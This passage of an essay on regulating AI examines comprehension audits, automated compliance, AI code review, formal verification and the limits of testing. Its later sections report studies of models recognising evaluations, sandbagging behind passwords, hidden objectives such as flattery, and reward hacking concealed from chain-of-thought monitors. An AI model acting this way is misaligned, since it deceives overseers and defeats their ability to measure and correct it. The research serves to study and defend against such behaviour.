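Bodkin and colleagues say the audit requires deep understanding only of things that people can understand, such as the code, the design and the team's decisions. This is their reply to the objection that everyone would fail because nobody fully understands neural networks. It answers the objection, because a team ought to know what its scoring program does with an unfinished run even if nobody can fully explain the network being scored.

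But the reply also limits what passing the audit can show. The audit requires very little knowledge of the weights, so a team could pass even if it trained a dangerous model, as long as it understood its training method perfectly. The best argument for auditing everything other than the weights is that mistakes in training code and experiments end up in the weights, where they may be impossible to detect and hard to remove.

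Letting different people answer different questions can also leave knowledge of a system scattered, as the FAA's knowledge of MCAS was. A comprehension audit partly guards against this by requiring someone to explain how the components within a single contribution work together. However, two teams could each pass the audit even if nobody understood how their contributions interacted.

### Cramming and cheating

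Contributors might study the code just before the meeting, or have an AI system brief them. Short notice and unscripted follow-up questions, like the one about the unfinished run, make this harder. If staff studied all their work in advance because an audit might come, the audit would have achieved its purpose. Bodkin and colleagues cite experiments from 1996 in which people checked an automated aid more carefully when they felt accountable for the decision. Their reply mostly succeeds against last-minute cramming, provided the notice is short.

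They also rely on a blameless culture to remove the motive for cheating. The US Air Force's experience is a warning. Harper (2014), in *9 nuclear missile wing leaders fired; commander resigns*, reports that investigators found test material on the phones of nuclear missile officers at a base in Montana, and eventually implicated about half of the officers there. Newstalk KGVO's *Nuke Test Cheating Linked to Flawed Leadership* reports that top commanders had demanded perfect scores and tacitly condoned some rule-bending. The cheating might never have been discovered without an unrelated drug investigation. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *ICBM Force Retakes Nuclear Proficiency Exam* reports that nearly the whole missile force then retook the test, and 95.6% of the 472 officers passed, about the usual rate. Most officers evidently knew enough to pass honestly, which suggests that the pressure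 for perfection caused more of the cheating than ignorance did.

A comprehension audit requires only adequate answers, not perfect ones, and it protects the careers of the people questioned. But if a failure would delay a release worth billions of dollars, managers will still want their teams to pass, and a rule against retaliation won't stop them from coaching people or sending the most fluent speakers.

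### An untried rule in a race

No laboratory had tried comprehension audits when the paper appeared in October 2026, and Bodkin and colleagues concede that their grading rules are immature. They propose a three-month pilot of at least 22 audits, which would give a 90% chance of finding at least one failure if one in ten contributions would fail. Two auditors would work full-time, for a total of about 1,000 hours, and the company's staff would spend about 150 hours, not counting onboarding and setting up access. The auditors would grade separately, and the pilot would meet its target for consistent grading if they agreed at least 90% of the time.

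The pilot is a reasonable answer to the lack of experience, and a frontier developer could easily afford it. But it would leave out the part most likely to cause trouble, which is having to stop work after a failure. If nobody failed, the pilot also wouldn't show whether the staff understood everything or the examination didn't work.

Competition is the hardest objection to answer. The meetings take little time, but keeping human understanding up to date could take a lot, because AI produces work much faster than people can absorb it. A company that slowed down to do this would lose ground to one that didn't. Bodkin and colleagues answer that companies have their own reasons to avoid losing control of their research, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have promised outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. Neither promise includes testing what the staff understand. Boris Cherny,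 who created Anthropic's coding tool, has described the company as moving towards a stage where AI starts most of the agents and people step in only for exceptions.

Voluntary audits would probably weaken under this pressure, and Bodkin and colleagues accept that the strongest remedy is a legal requirement that binds all competitors. They don't regard the requirement as permanent and would give up human oversight if there were a strong safety case for doing without it, but they think nobody has yet shown that AI reviewers are an adequate substitute.

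## Handing verification to machines

If people can't read everything that AI systems write, machines could do the checking. A few companies already work this way. In February 2026, three engineers at StrongDM, a security software company, described a "software factory" in which AI agents write, test and release the code. No human writes or reviews any of it, according to Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* People design the specifications, choose the test scenarios and watch the scores.

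Machine checking takes two forms. An AI reviewer reads code or company records much as a person would and gives an opinion that may be wrong. Formal verification uses a simpler program, called a proof checker, to confirm each step of a mathematical proof that the code meets its specification.

### Rules that wait until machines can comply

Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, argue that no amount of human effort will keep future AI systems within the law. The systems change so often that an assessment is likely to be out of date by the time the assessor finishes it. They would replace the assessor with a program called the Inspector, which reports which rule a system breaks and where. A second program, the Mechanic, repairs the fault, perhaps by filtering a dataset or retraining a model, and runs the Inspector again. The cycle repeats until the Inspector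 finds no violations. The altered system can then go into use without a person testing it.

Marino and Lane consider it an especially serious mistake for the Inspector to pass a system that breaks the rules. Their loop makes this mistake more likely. Suppose the Inspector wrongly passes 1% of bad versions, and the Mechanic can't fix the fault but keeps producing new versions. If the Inspector's mistakes are independent, the chance that it passes at least one of 30 bad versions is 1 − 0.99^30, or about 26%. A regulator would need to limit the number of attempts or keep a test hidden from the Mechanic.

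The Institute for Law & AI has published a more cautious proposal. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) expect AI to make many compliance tasks cheap, including attacking models to find their flaws, running safety evaluations and filing transparency reports. The two, who generally disagree about how strictly to regulate AI, propose "automatability triggers", under which a legislature passes a rule now but it takes effect only when AI can do most of the compliance work cheaply.

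O'Keefe and Frazier imagine a law, with placeholder numbers throughout, against exporting the weights of certain models without permission. It covers models that took more than $10 million in computing power to train and could raise a novice's chance of engineering a pathogen by 50%, or cut the cost of doing so by 50%. Human experts now do much of this assessment, which a large firm can afford but a small one may not be able to. The law would therefore take effect one month after the commerce secretary determined that an automated system could do the assessment. The system would have to misclassify no more than 1% of harmless models and no more than 1% of dangerous ones. It would also have to cost at most $10,000 per model, be available to every affected firm on fair terms, and produce a summary that a person could review.

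The trigger limits the cost for every firm, whereas a computing-power threshold only exempts smaller ones. Anyone who builds a compliance tool would also have a market for it. But O'Keefe and Frazier concede that the dangerous capability might arrive before the tool that can detect it, in which case the law would have no effect when people most needed it.

The error limits would also be very hard to verify. To be 95% confident that a tool misses no more than 1% of dangerous models, the secretary would have to see it identify about 300 of them without a miss, because 0.99^299 is just under 0.05. Nobody has 300 such models. Testers could make variants of a few, but identifying those would be weak evidence that the tool could identify a new design, and human experts would still have to determine which variants were dangerous. Triggers suit simpler duties better, such as filing a report or recording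 who has access to the weights, because officials can easily check the tool's answer.

Some compliance work will remain expensive. O'Keefe and Frazier mention guarding a data centre, tests that require human testers, and compulsory waiting periods. They expect these costs to be larger than the law professor Paul Ohm does. He thinks AI will push the cost of compliance close to zero.

They also suggest that the law could presume that a firm is compliant if it properly used an approved tool, unless it gave the tool misleading information. Volkswagen's cars passed an approved test for years, so a regulator that offered this protection would need a separate way to find what the tool had missed.

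### What AI code reviewers catch and miss

Researchers have measured AI reviewers most carefully on code. At Anthropic, a Claude model reads every proposed change before it enters the company's codebase. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a retrospective analysis which found that automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot site, before release. Anthropic's engineers had missed these bugs, so catching a third would have been a real gain. But Anthropic doesn't say how many false alarms its engineers would have had to examine.

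Yang, He and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*. They collected bugs that people had confirmed and fixed, traced each one to the change that introduced it, and gave that change to AI reviewers without saying that it contained a bug. On 1,000 changes from 98 open-source projects, Claude Opus 5 named the bug among its top five comments 71.9% of the time. Five months earlier, Claude Opus 4.6 had done so 47.7% of the time. Each Opus 5 review cost about $3 and took about ten minutes.

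Human reviewers had caught half of these bugs before the change was accepted, and Opus 5 found 79.6% of those. It found 64.2% of the other half, which were discovered only later. Together, people and AI would therefore have caught 82.1% of the bugs (50% + 0.642 × 50%) and missed about 18 in every 100. The real proportion missed may be higher, because the test can't include bugs that nobody has ever found.

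The AI reviewers' detection rates fell by up to 25.5% on a large company's private code, which no model had seen in training. This was partly because only 22.8% of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects. To find the rest, a reviewer had to know the wider system or run the program, and even Opus 5 ran code in fewer than a tenth of its steps. Yang and colleagues also found that reviewers sometimes believed misleading comments or descriptions. This is a serious weakness in a regulator's tool, because a dishonest company can write misleading comments deliberately.

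Other studies found weaker performance. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) tested five models and reports an F1 score of 0.847 on artificial examples but only 0.066 on real changes. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed bugs and false alarms. The models included Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, and newer ones would probably do better, but an agency that approves a reviewer because it found planted bugs may be approving one that does poorly on real changes. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) tested reviews that run over several rounds while programmers revise the code, and found that existing review tools missed many defects.

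AI reviewers also report faults in correct code. According to *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), asking a model to explain its decision and propose a fix can make this worse. Yang and colleagues found that instructions to explore more thoroughly improved bug detection by up to 5.8%, but they didn't measure false alarms. The two results are compatible, since a reviewer that reports more faults will usually find more real bugs and also raise more false alarms. Somebody then has to separate the two, which brings back some of the work that automation was supposed to remove.

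### Who checks the checker

If a second AI system checks the reviewer, something has to check the second system too. Adding reviewers helps only if they catch bugs the others miss. If three reviewers each miss 30% of bugs and their mistakes are independent, 2.7% of bugs get past all three. If they all miss the same bugs, 30% get through no matter how many such reviewers are added.

AI systems may resemble the second case. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) cites Kim and colleagues' analysis of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so a second opinion may add less as AI reviewers improve.

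In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested pairs of LLM authors and reviewers on 116 programming problems. The reviewer read the author's solution without running it, then submitted either the original or a corrected version. The table gives the share of final programs that passed hidden tests.

| Author | No review | Claude Opus 4.7 reviews | Codex GPT-5.5 reviews |
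|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| Codex GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When Claude reviewed its own work, it repaired three solutions and broke three. Codex repaired three of Claude's solutions and broke 13. But Codex improved its own work considerably, so the results can't be explained only by a reviewer missing the same errors as the author. The reviewer's ability relative to the author's seems to matter at least as much. If so, a regulator would have particular trouble checking code from the most capable model, because there would be no stronger model to review it.

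Song tried to separate the two effects, using 30 programs and documents that contained 150 planted errors. Together, two reviews by the model that had written them found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one with a review by another company's model raised this to 56.7%. However, two reviews by the other company's model did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the improvement may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. The study is small, and Song could not fully verify the records for the same-model reviews.

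*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that AI reviewers will repeat the author's errors unless they check the code against an independent specification, but it acknowledges that none of the studies it cites tested this directly. Using an AI reviewer from a different developer is an easy precaution, but nobody knows how much independence it provides.

When AI reviewers check code, the final check is done by people who plant bugs, count how many the reviewers miss and investigate the failures that reach customers. These people have to be able to recognise a bug. In formal verification, the final check is done by a proof checker, a program that follows fixed rules and that experts can examine once on behalf of everyone who uses it.

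### What a proof guarantees

Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues (2025), in *Software is Infrastructure*, use a small function that calculates factorials. The factorial of 5, for example, is 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 = 120. The function has two rules:

fact(0) = 1

fact(*n*) = *n* × fact(*n* − 1) for any other *n*

A specification might require that for every whole number *n* from 0 upwards, fact(*n*) finishes and returns the factorial of *n*. A proof can cover all these values, whereas a tester who tried a thousand of them would still not know about the next one. For 0, the function correctly returns 1, which is the factorial of 0 by definition. Suppose it also gives the right answer for some number *k*. Then for *k* + 1 it multiplies the factorial of *k* by *k* + 1, which gives the factorial of *k* + 1. Since the function is right for 0, it is also right for 1, then for 2, and so on for every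 whole number.

Yet when Bernardi and colleagues ran the function on 30 in two programming languages, Haskell gave the correct 33-digit number, while OCaml gave 458793068007522304, which is far too small. OCaml's ordinary integers have a fixed size, and a result that is too large wraps round like a car's odometer. On a typical modern computer, this happens from the factorial of 21 onwards. Every step of the proof was valid, but the proof assumed whole numbers of unlimited size. Anyone who tried to prove the same specification for OCaml's actual integers would have failed at the step from 20 to 21, and so found the bug.

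The proof also doesn't cover negative numbers, because the specification leaves them out. If someone enters −1, the function calls itself with −2, then −3, and so on until the computer runs out of memory. The proof doesn't establish how long the program takes, whether the compiler translated it correctly, or whether a factorial is what the user needs.

Trying to prove that the code met its specification would have exposed the braking controller's faulty timer, but probably not MCAS's reliance on one sensor, because that reliance was part of the specification.

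### Rice's theorem

Nobody can build a regulator's ideal tool, one that would always determine correctly whether any given program complied with any given specification. Henry Gordon Rice proved this in the early 1950s. His theorem shows that no procedure can decide correctly, for every program, whether what the program computes has a particular property, unless the property is a trivial one that all programs have or none do.

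No checker can tell, for every program, whether it calculates factorials. Suppose such a checker existed. For any program P, someone could write a new program that runs P, ignores the result, and then calculates a factorial. The new program works only if P finishes, so the checker's answer would reveal whether P finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can work this out for every program.

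The theorem applies only to a checker that must handle every program and always give an answer. It is still possible to prove something about a particular program, as with the factorial function. A practical tool may return "don't know", or accept only programs written in a restricted style.

Most usefully for regulation, the developer can supply the proof. Finding a proof may be hard, but checking one is mechanical, because the checker only has to confirm that each step follows the rules. An agency could put the burden on the developer by refusing any safety-critical code that came without a proof. It would then reject some correct programs, and their developers would have to rewrite them in a form they could prove correct.

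### Proofs written by AI

Formal verification used to be too expensive for most software because a single difficult step could take a specialist days. AI changes this because it can attempt the proofs and a proof checker catches its mistakes, so a wrong attempt only wastes some computing time. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes a language model as a "tireless, fallible generator" of possible proofs.

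*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) tests this on Iris, a library for reasoning about programs in which several tasks share the same memory. Its proofs are among the hardest in the field. Claude Opus 4.7 had up to 30 attempts to prove each lemma, or intermediate result, and the proof checker returned the error after each failed attempt. The surrounding software blocked commands that would let the model skip a proof or assume its conclusion. Opus 4.7 proved all 4,257 lemmas in the four core parts of Iris, and 217 more about the standard libraries of the Rust programming language. Earlier systems had proved between 12% and 48% of the theorems in generally easier collections.

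People had written the statements of these lemmas, and proofs of most of them were already public, so the model's training data may have included some of those proofs. But the model also proved 72 lemmas that Iris's developers had not yet translated for Lean, a different proof checker, so memorization is less likely to explain the whole result.

Writing a large program and its proof together is harder. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 43 software projects, with 743 functions to write and 2,705 specifications to prove. The best agent completed 27 projects, and no agent completed the ten hardest. The agents tended to work on each specification separately instead of first proving general results they could reuse. When they rewrote one part of a project, they sometimes broke proofs elsewhere.

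Some verified software is already in commercial use, and verification doesn't have to make programs slower. Lean (2026), the project behind the proof checker, describes a component of Amazon's AWS Clean Rooms that adds random noise to data to protect people's privacy. The component's proof runs to more than 12,000 lines, and one of the component's main functions is more than twice as fast as the equivalent in another library. Bernardi and colleagues report that a verified compiler allowed Airbus to improve the worst-case running time of some of its software by 12%.

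Most AI-written code still comes without a proof. Anthropic's agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler in two weeks for under $20,000, but de Moura (2026) pointed out in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* that nobody was formally verifying the compiler. De Moura, who created Lean, thought in February that AI could not yet prove such a compiler correct. Ye's agents completed real but more modest projects later in the year.

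### Proving the wrong thing

A proof is only as useful as its specification. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) measured how well AI writes specifications, using 500 real bug reports for which a correct repair already existed. Claude Opus 4.8, working normally, produced repairs that passed the hidden tests in 85.0% of cases. AI auditors then looked for inputs on which those repairs behaved differently from the correct one. They found flaws in nearly a third of the repairs, which lowered the success rate to 58.2% of all cases.

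When Ma and colleagues gave the model a correct formal specification, its repairs passed the hidden tests in 95.1% of cases, and nearly all of those repairs also passed verification. When the model had to write the specification itself, it did no better than with no specification. In a separate test, only 56% of the specifications it wrote passed an audit, and most of those that failed covered only part of the behaviour the bug report required.

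In one of these reports, a user complained that a charting program cut off part of a histogram. The correct specification requires a box that contains every point of the drawing and has at least one point touching each side. If the specification omitted the second requirement, a program that always drew an enormous box would still satisfy it, and the proof checker would accept a valid proof that it did.

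Ma and colleagues acknowledge that no proof can establish that a specification matches what people meant. AI can still help find bad specifications. Ye and colleagues let their agents prove that a specification was impossible to satisfy, which exposed errors that human reviewers had missed. But this doesn't catch omissions like the one in the histogram example, because an incomplete specification is easier to satisfy. Only someone who knows what the program is for is likely to notice such an omission.

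The proof checker may also contain mistakes. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reports that a bug in all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1 made a tiny bogus proof of the theorem appear valid. Anthropic had recently announced a complete formal proof of the same theorem in 13 million lines, far more than a person could check by hand. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug.

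Software that a proof relies on can also fail. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the programmer kirancodes describes testing a verified file-compression program with many unusual inputs and finding two faults. One was a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that the proof assumed was correct. The other, which no specification had ruled out, would have let an attacker disable the program. Formal verification therefore shortens the regress of checkers without eliminating it. But everyone who uses Lean relies on the same checker and runtime, so many people have a reason to look for faults there, and one repair benefits them all.

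### Proofs about neural networks

All these results concern ordinary code. Proving anything useful about a large neural network is much harder, though Rice's theorem isn't the main obstacle. If a model accepts inputs of limited length and runs for a limited time, someone could in principle check every input. In practice there are far too many, since a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments can receive 10^500 different prompts just 100 fragments long.

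A proof avoids checking every case by using the program's structure, as the factorial proof did by moving from *k* to *k* + 1. Programmers also divide their software into functions with separate jobs, and can prove each one correct before combining them. Training doesn't divide a network's weights in this way.

Writing the specification may be harder still. A regulator might want proof that a model will never help a novice make a pathogen, but nobody knows how to state that as a precise condition on text, because whether an answer helps depends on what the reader already knows and can find elsewhere. Researchers can prove narrower facts, such as that slightly altering a particular picture won't change the label a small network gives it, but a licensing agency would learn very little from that about the risk of catastrophe.

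For now, formal verification is more useful for the code around a model than for the model itself. In the customer-records example, the developer could prove that no command from the agent can delete a record until a human clicks the button. The proof would hold whatever the weights contained, provided that the specification covered every route to the records. The proof would not ensure that the person clicking had read the request. The provably safe AI that Judge and colleagues hope for would need proofs about the system's own behaviour, and none of the 2026 results provides them.

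### The expertise that remains

Machines can already do much of the work of writing proofs and looking for ordinary bugs. People still have to decide which properties matter, approve the specifications, judge the assumptions about hardware and supporting software, and measure what AI reviewers miss.

Reading specifications may not take much less time than reading code. The projects in Ye and colleagues' test have more than three specifications for every function. The factorial specification is about as long as the function itself. Reading specifications saves more time when a short requirement governs a long program, as with the rule about deleting records, because the reader can ignore most of the code.

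The work also demands an unusual combination of skills. A person who approves a braking specification has to understand both brakes and formal logic. Bernardi and colleagues, who have taught formal methods for nearly a decade, report that the vast majority of their students don't see why a mathematical approach deserves any attention.

Machine verification reduces the hours experts spend on each line of code, but not the expertise they need. It also makes each expert's mistakes more consequential, because an omission in one specification can affect every program proved against it. Regulators who rely on proofs should therefore test the people who approve specifications, for instance by removing one requirement and seeing whether they notice.

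## Can testing replace reading the code?

Nobody can read a large neural network's weights or prove much about them, so a regulator has to test the network to learn how it behaves. People disagree about how much a regulator misses by relying on tests. Some think it misses very little, because it cares what a product does, and a laboratory can measure that without understanding how the product works, just as examiners license doctors without looking at their brains.

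Others reply that a finite test covers only the situations someone thought to try. An engineer who read the braking controller's code could find the slow timer, which the stopping test was bound to miss. Judge and colleagues argue that deep learning makes the problem worse, because a system's behaviour emerges from training rather than from a designer's intentions. That leaves no design to consult about the untested cases. Testing is even less reliable when a system can detect that it is being tested, as Volkswagen's cars could.

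### The tests that exist now

The European Union's AI Act brings AI into the CE marking system. Before selling a system for one of the Act's "high-risk" uses, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets requirements on matters such as data quality, human oversight and accuracy. For seven of the Act's eight groups of high-risk uses, including recruitment, credit scoring, education and border control, the provider does this assessment itself, with no outsider involved, according to the European Commission's *Article 43*. *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, from the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the rules, lists the steps. The provider verifies its own quality-management system, examines its own technical documentation to judge whether the AI system complies, and checks that it developed the system as the documentation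 describes.

The remaining group is biometric systems, such as face recognition. A provider that has followed official European standards may either assess itself or hire a notified body, which reviews the quality-management system and the documentation. If no such standards exist, the provider must use a notified body. For systems that police or immigration authorities will use, a public supervisory authority does this review instead of a notified body.

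None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, amended the Act. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), the high-risk rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the eight groups of uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts. The law firm Cobalt explains that the EU delayed the rules because the standards and the assessment system weren't ready. Once the EU publishes a standard, authorities will presume that a provider who follows it complies with the matching part of the Act. Much therefore depends on which measurements the standards' drafters require.

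The Act's conformity assessment applies to particular uses, so a general-purpose model doesn't go through it just because it is powerful. Developers run their own evaluations of those models before release. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control over the model, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Outside testers took part in all three misuse assessments. Google was also giving the US government early access under the voluntary federal process, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*.

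These evaluations are only loosely compliance tests, because the developer largely decides what to measure and what result is good enough. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors define their own criteria instead of using the company's, and would protect the auditors' criteria against gaming.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a company relies on its prompt alone to stop the customer-records agent from deleting anything without permission. It tries 1,000 realistic requests, and the agent never makes an unauthorised deletion. As with the comprehension audits, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the true failure rate. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would happen only one time in twenty:

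(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

When *p* is small, (1 − *p*)^*n* is close to e^(−*pn*), and e^(−3) is about 0.05. So *pn* is about 3, and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the statistical rule of three, 1,000 trials without a failure let the company be 95% confident that the agent fails in no more than 0.3% of cases. If the agent handles 20,000 requests a day, that still allows about 60 wrongly deleted records a day. To lower the limit to one deletion in a given period, the company would need three clean trials for every request in that period, which is 60,000 trials for a day and about 22 million for a year. Computers can run that many trials, but something also has to judge the results correctly. An engineer could instead write the few lines of code that block the delete command, and a colleague could check them in an afternoon.

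The rule also assumes that the trials are a random sample of the requests the agent will receive. Suppose the agent deletes both records whenever someone asks it to merge two duplicates, and one request in 10,000 is of this kind. A random sample of 1,000 will probably contain none. The bound is still correct, because the true failure rate is only 0.01%. But if the company then buys a competitor and merging duplicates becomes a fifth of the agent's work, the failure rate rises to 20% even though nobody has changed the agent. An attacker could make the agent fail every time by sending only merge requests.

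The bound also weakens if the agent can recognise tests. If it behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, and recognises 90% of them, only about 100 of the 1,000 trials show its normal behaviour, and the bound becomes 3/100, or 3%. If it recognises every test, no number of trials is enough. The tester usually doesn't know what share of the tests the agent recognises.

### How often models recognise a test

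In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts to classify, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about every transcript, such as whether somebody genuinely needed the answer, and combined the replies into a score. They measured success as the chance that a randomly chosen test gets a more test-like score than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. The models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and in each of the three commercial families the newest model did best. The top scorer, Claude Opus 4.6, is no longer Anthropic's latest model.

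Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper limit, since a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. This also assumes that the models answer honestly. Models mention a suspected test much less often when they aren't asked. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), the rate stayed below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) gives roughly 9% for Claude Opus 4.7 in one of Anthropic's alignment evaluations. But Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the rate rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. These rates are lower limits on how often models notice tests, because a model may respond to signs of a test without writing about them.

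An auditor needs to know only whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test, not whether it is aware in any deep sense. Studies of this behavior conflict. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff inserted remarks about being in a test into the reasoning of openly available models and found little effect on the answers. Aranguri and Bloom found that such remarks made one model, Kimi K2.5, refuse more requests. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that when Anthropic suppressed signs of test recognition inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model became more likely to misbehave in some cases.

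Part of the conflict may come from studying whether models say they are being tested instead of whether they recognise it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence that models which learned about evaluations in training may behave more safely even when they never mention one. Removing a sentence about being tested from a model's reasoning wouldn't undo that. The same difficulty affects attempts to make models safer. When OpenAI and Apollo Research trained models not to act covertly, covert behaviour fell, but the models also became better at recognising their situation. *The Evaluation Differential* points out that some of the improvement may therefore exist only in tests.

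*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator has already declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. This was a respectable decision, but a licensing law would have to specify what happens in such cases. *The Evaluation Differential* proposes an audit procedure that ends in a restricted claim instead of a score. A regulator could rely on such a claim more safely than on a pass. For example, the claim might be that the agent deleted nothing in 1,000 requests taken from last month's traffic, and that it probably recognised 400 of them as tests.

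Testers can also make their tests more like real use. OpenAI researchers have proposed taking real conversations, removing the last reply and having a new model write its own, which helps make the tests a fair sample of real use. But past conversations may contain no opportunity for the model to steal its own weights or help with a new kind of weapon. Testers have to invent those situations, which makes them easier for the model to recognise as tests.

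### What auditors find with more access

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The model had learned to do whatever would score highly with the program that rated its answers in training, including where that program's scoring was mistaken. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only converse with the model, and failed. This is the usual evidence for giving auditors deep access, but it comes from one model and a single team without that access. Because the successful teams had both the weights and the training data, the result also doesn't show which mattered more.

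The UK AI Security Institute ran a harder game later that year, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025). A red team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. Entering the password proved that the ability was still there. The other three did not underperform deliberately, but the red team gave them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors. A blue team of three or four people then had 160 working hours to find the underperformers. They could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity.

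The blue team classified only one of the five models correctly. It judged all three honest models dishonest and missed one of the two dishonest ones. The red team had trained the dishonest models to underperform by imitating a weaker model's answers, so their mistakes looked natural. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, the blue team got two right, slightly below the 2.5 expected from random guessing. A licensing agency with these results would have refused harmless models and approved a deceptive one.

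Training on a single correct answer to a test question was enough to restore an underperforming model's full ability. The same training sometimes improved the honest models too, so the auditors couldn't easily tell a hidden ability from a newly learned one. But a regulator worried about cyberattacks mainly wants to know the most a model can do, and can measure that after the training without deciding whether the model was hiding anything.

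The method needs a correct answer to train on. Training on tests where the models had performed honestly didn't help, so an auditor looking for a dangerous new skill might have to supply an example of it. Taylor and colleagues also caution that a password-locked model's abilities may be easier to recover than those of a model that learned to underperform on its own. They used ten models in all, including those in a practice game, and say this is too few for any statistical guarantee.

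In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human auditors with an AI agent so that they could repeat the exercise many times. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. For each behaviour, they combined two ways of training it in with two ways of training the model not to confess. The agent, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

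| What the agent could use besides ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Summaries of 50 conversations from an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| A change to the model's internal activity, meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| A second AI that writes many openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| A second AI that sets up conversations in which the model writes the user's part | 53.2% |
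| A second AI that writes plain text for the model to continue | 58.0% |

The three best tools are all black-box, meaning that none requires the weights. One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. When the agent made the model write the user's messages, the model invented users who worked at Anthropic, and the agent guessed the rest of the behavior from that. No tool that examined the model's internals helped in that case.

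These results suggest that having the weights doesn't guarantee that an auditor will see more. But they don't show that a customer's access is enough, because commercial services often prevent users from writing the start of a model's answer or dropping the chat format. The agent was also a small model that used some of its tools badly, so a better one might gain more from white-box access. The success rates also depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the models being audited. In the group hardest to audit, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which group a real model with a hidden aim would resemble.

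Together, the experiments suggest that an auditor should ask for the training data, permission to retrain the model and full control over its input before asking for the weights themselves. They also show that a failed search is poor evidence that a model has no hidden behaviour, since an investigation that finds such behaviour 35.5% of the time misses it nearly two times in three.

### Reading a model's reasoning

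Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning may be the most readable part of the system. It is more like a programmer's comments than source code, because it may describe what the system is doing but doesn't determine it the way code does. Still, it can show plainly what a model intends. In OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), models that planned to cheat on a programming task often wrote something like "Let's hack", which a second model could flag. When OpenAI penalised such thoughts, most of the cheating continued, but the models stopped revealing their intentions.

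Google did much the same thing by accident. During one small training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts (getting a high score without doing the task as intended) also applied to the model's written reasoning. Google reported the run, which wasn't part of any production model, in its October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, and Cheng (2026) quotes the figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the course of training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty didn't apply to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

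An auditor who judged that run by the model's reasoning alone would have reported a large improvement while the model was getting worse. Even an auditor who noticed every shortcut the model mentioned would have caught only 63.6% of the shortcuts it took, down from 88.8%.

An auditor who relies on a model's written reasoning therefore has to find out how the developer trained it. A promise not to penalise the reasoning isn't enough, because a developer can do so by mistake, as Google did. The auditor needs the training records and someone at the company who can explain what each score depended on, which is the sort of question a comprehension audit would cover. Even then, finding no written plan to cheat proves little, though finding one is a good reason to investigate.

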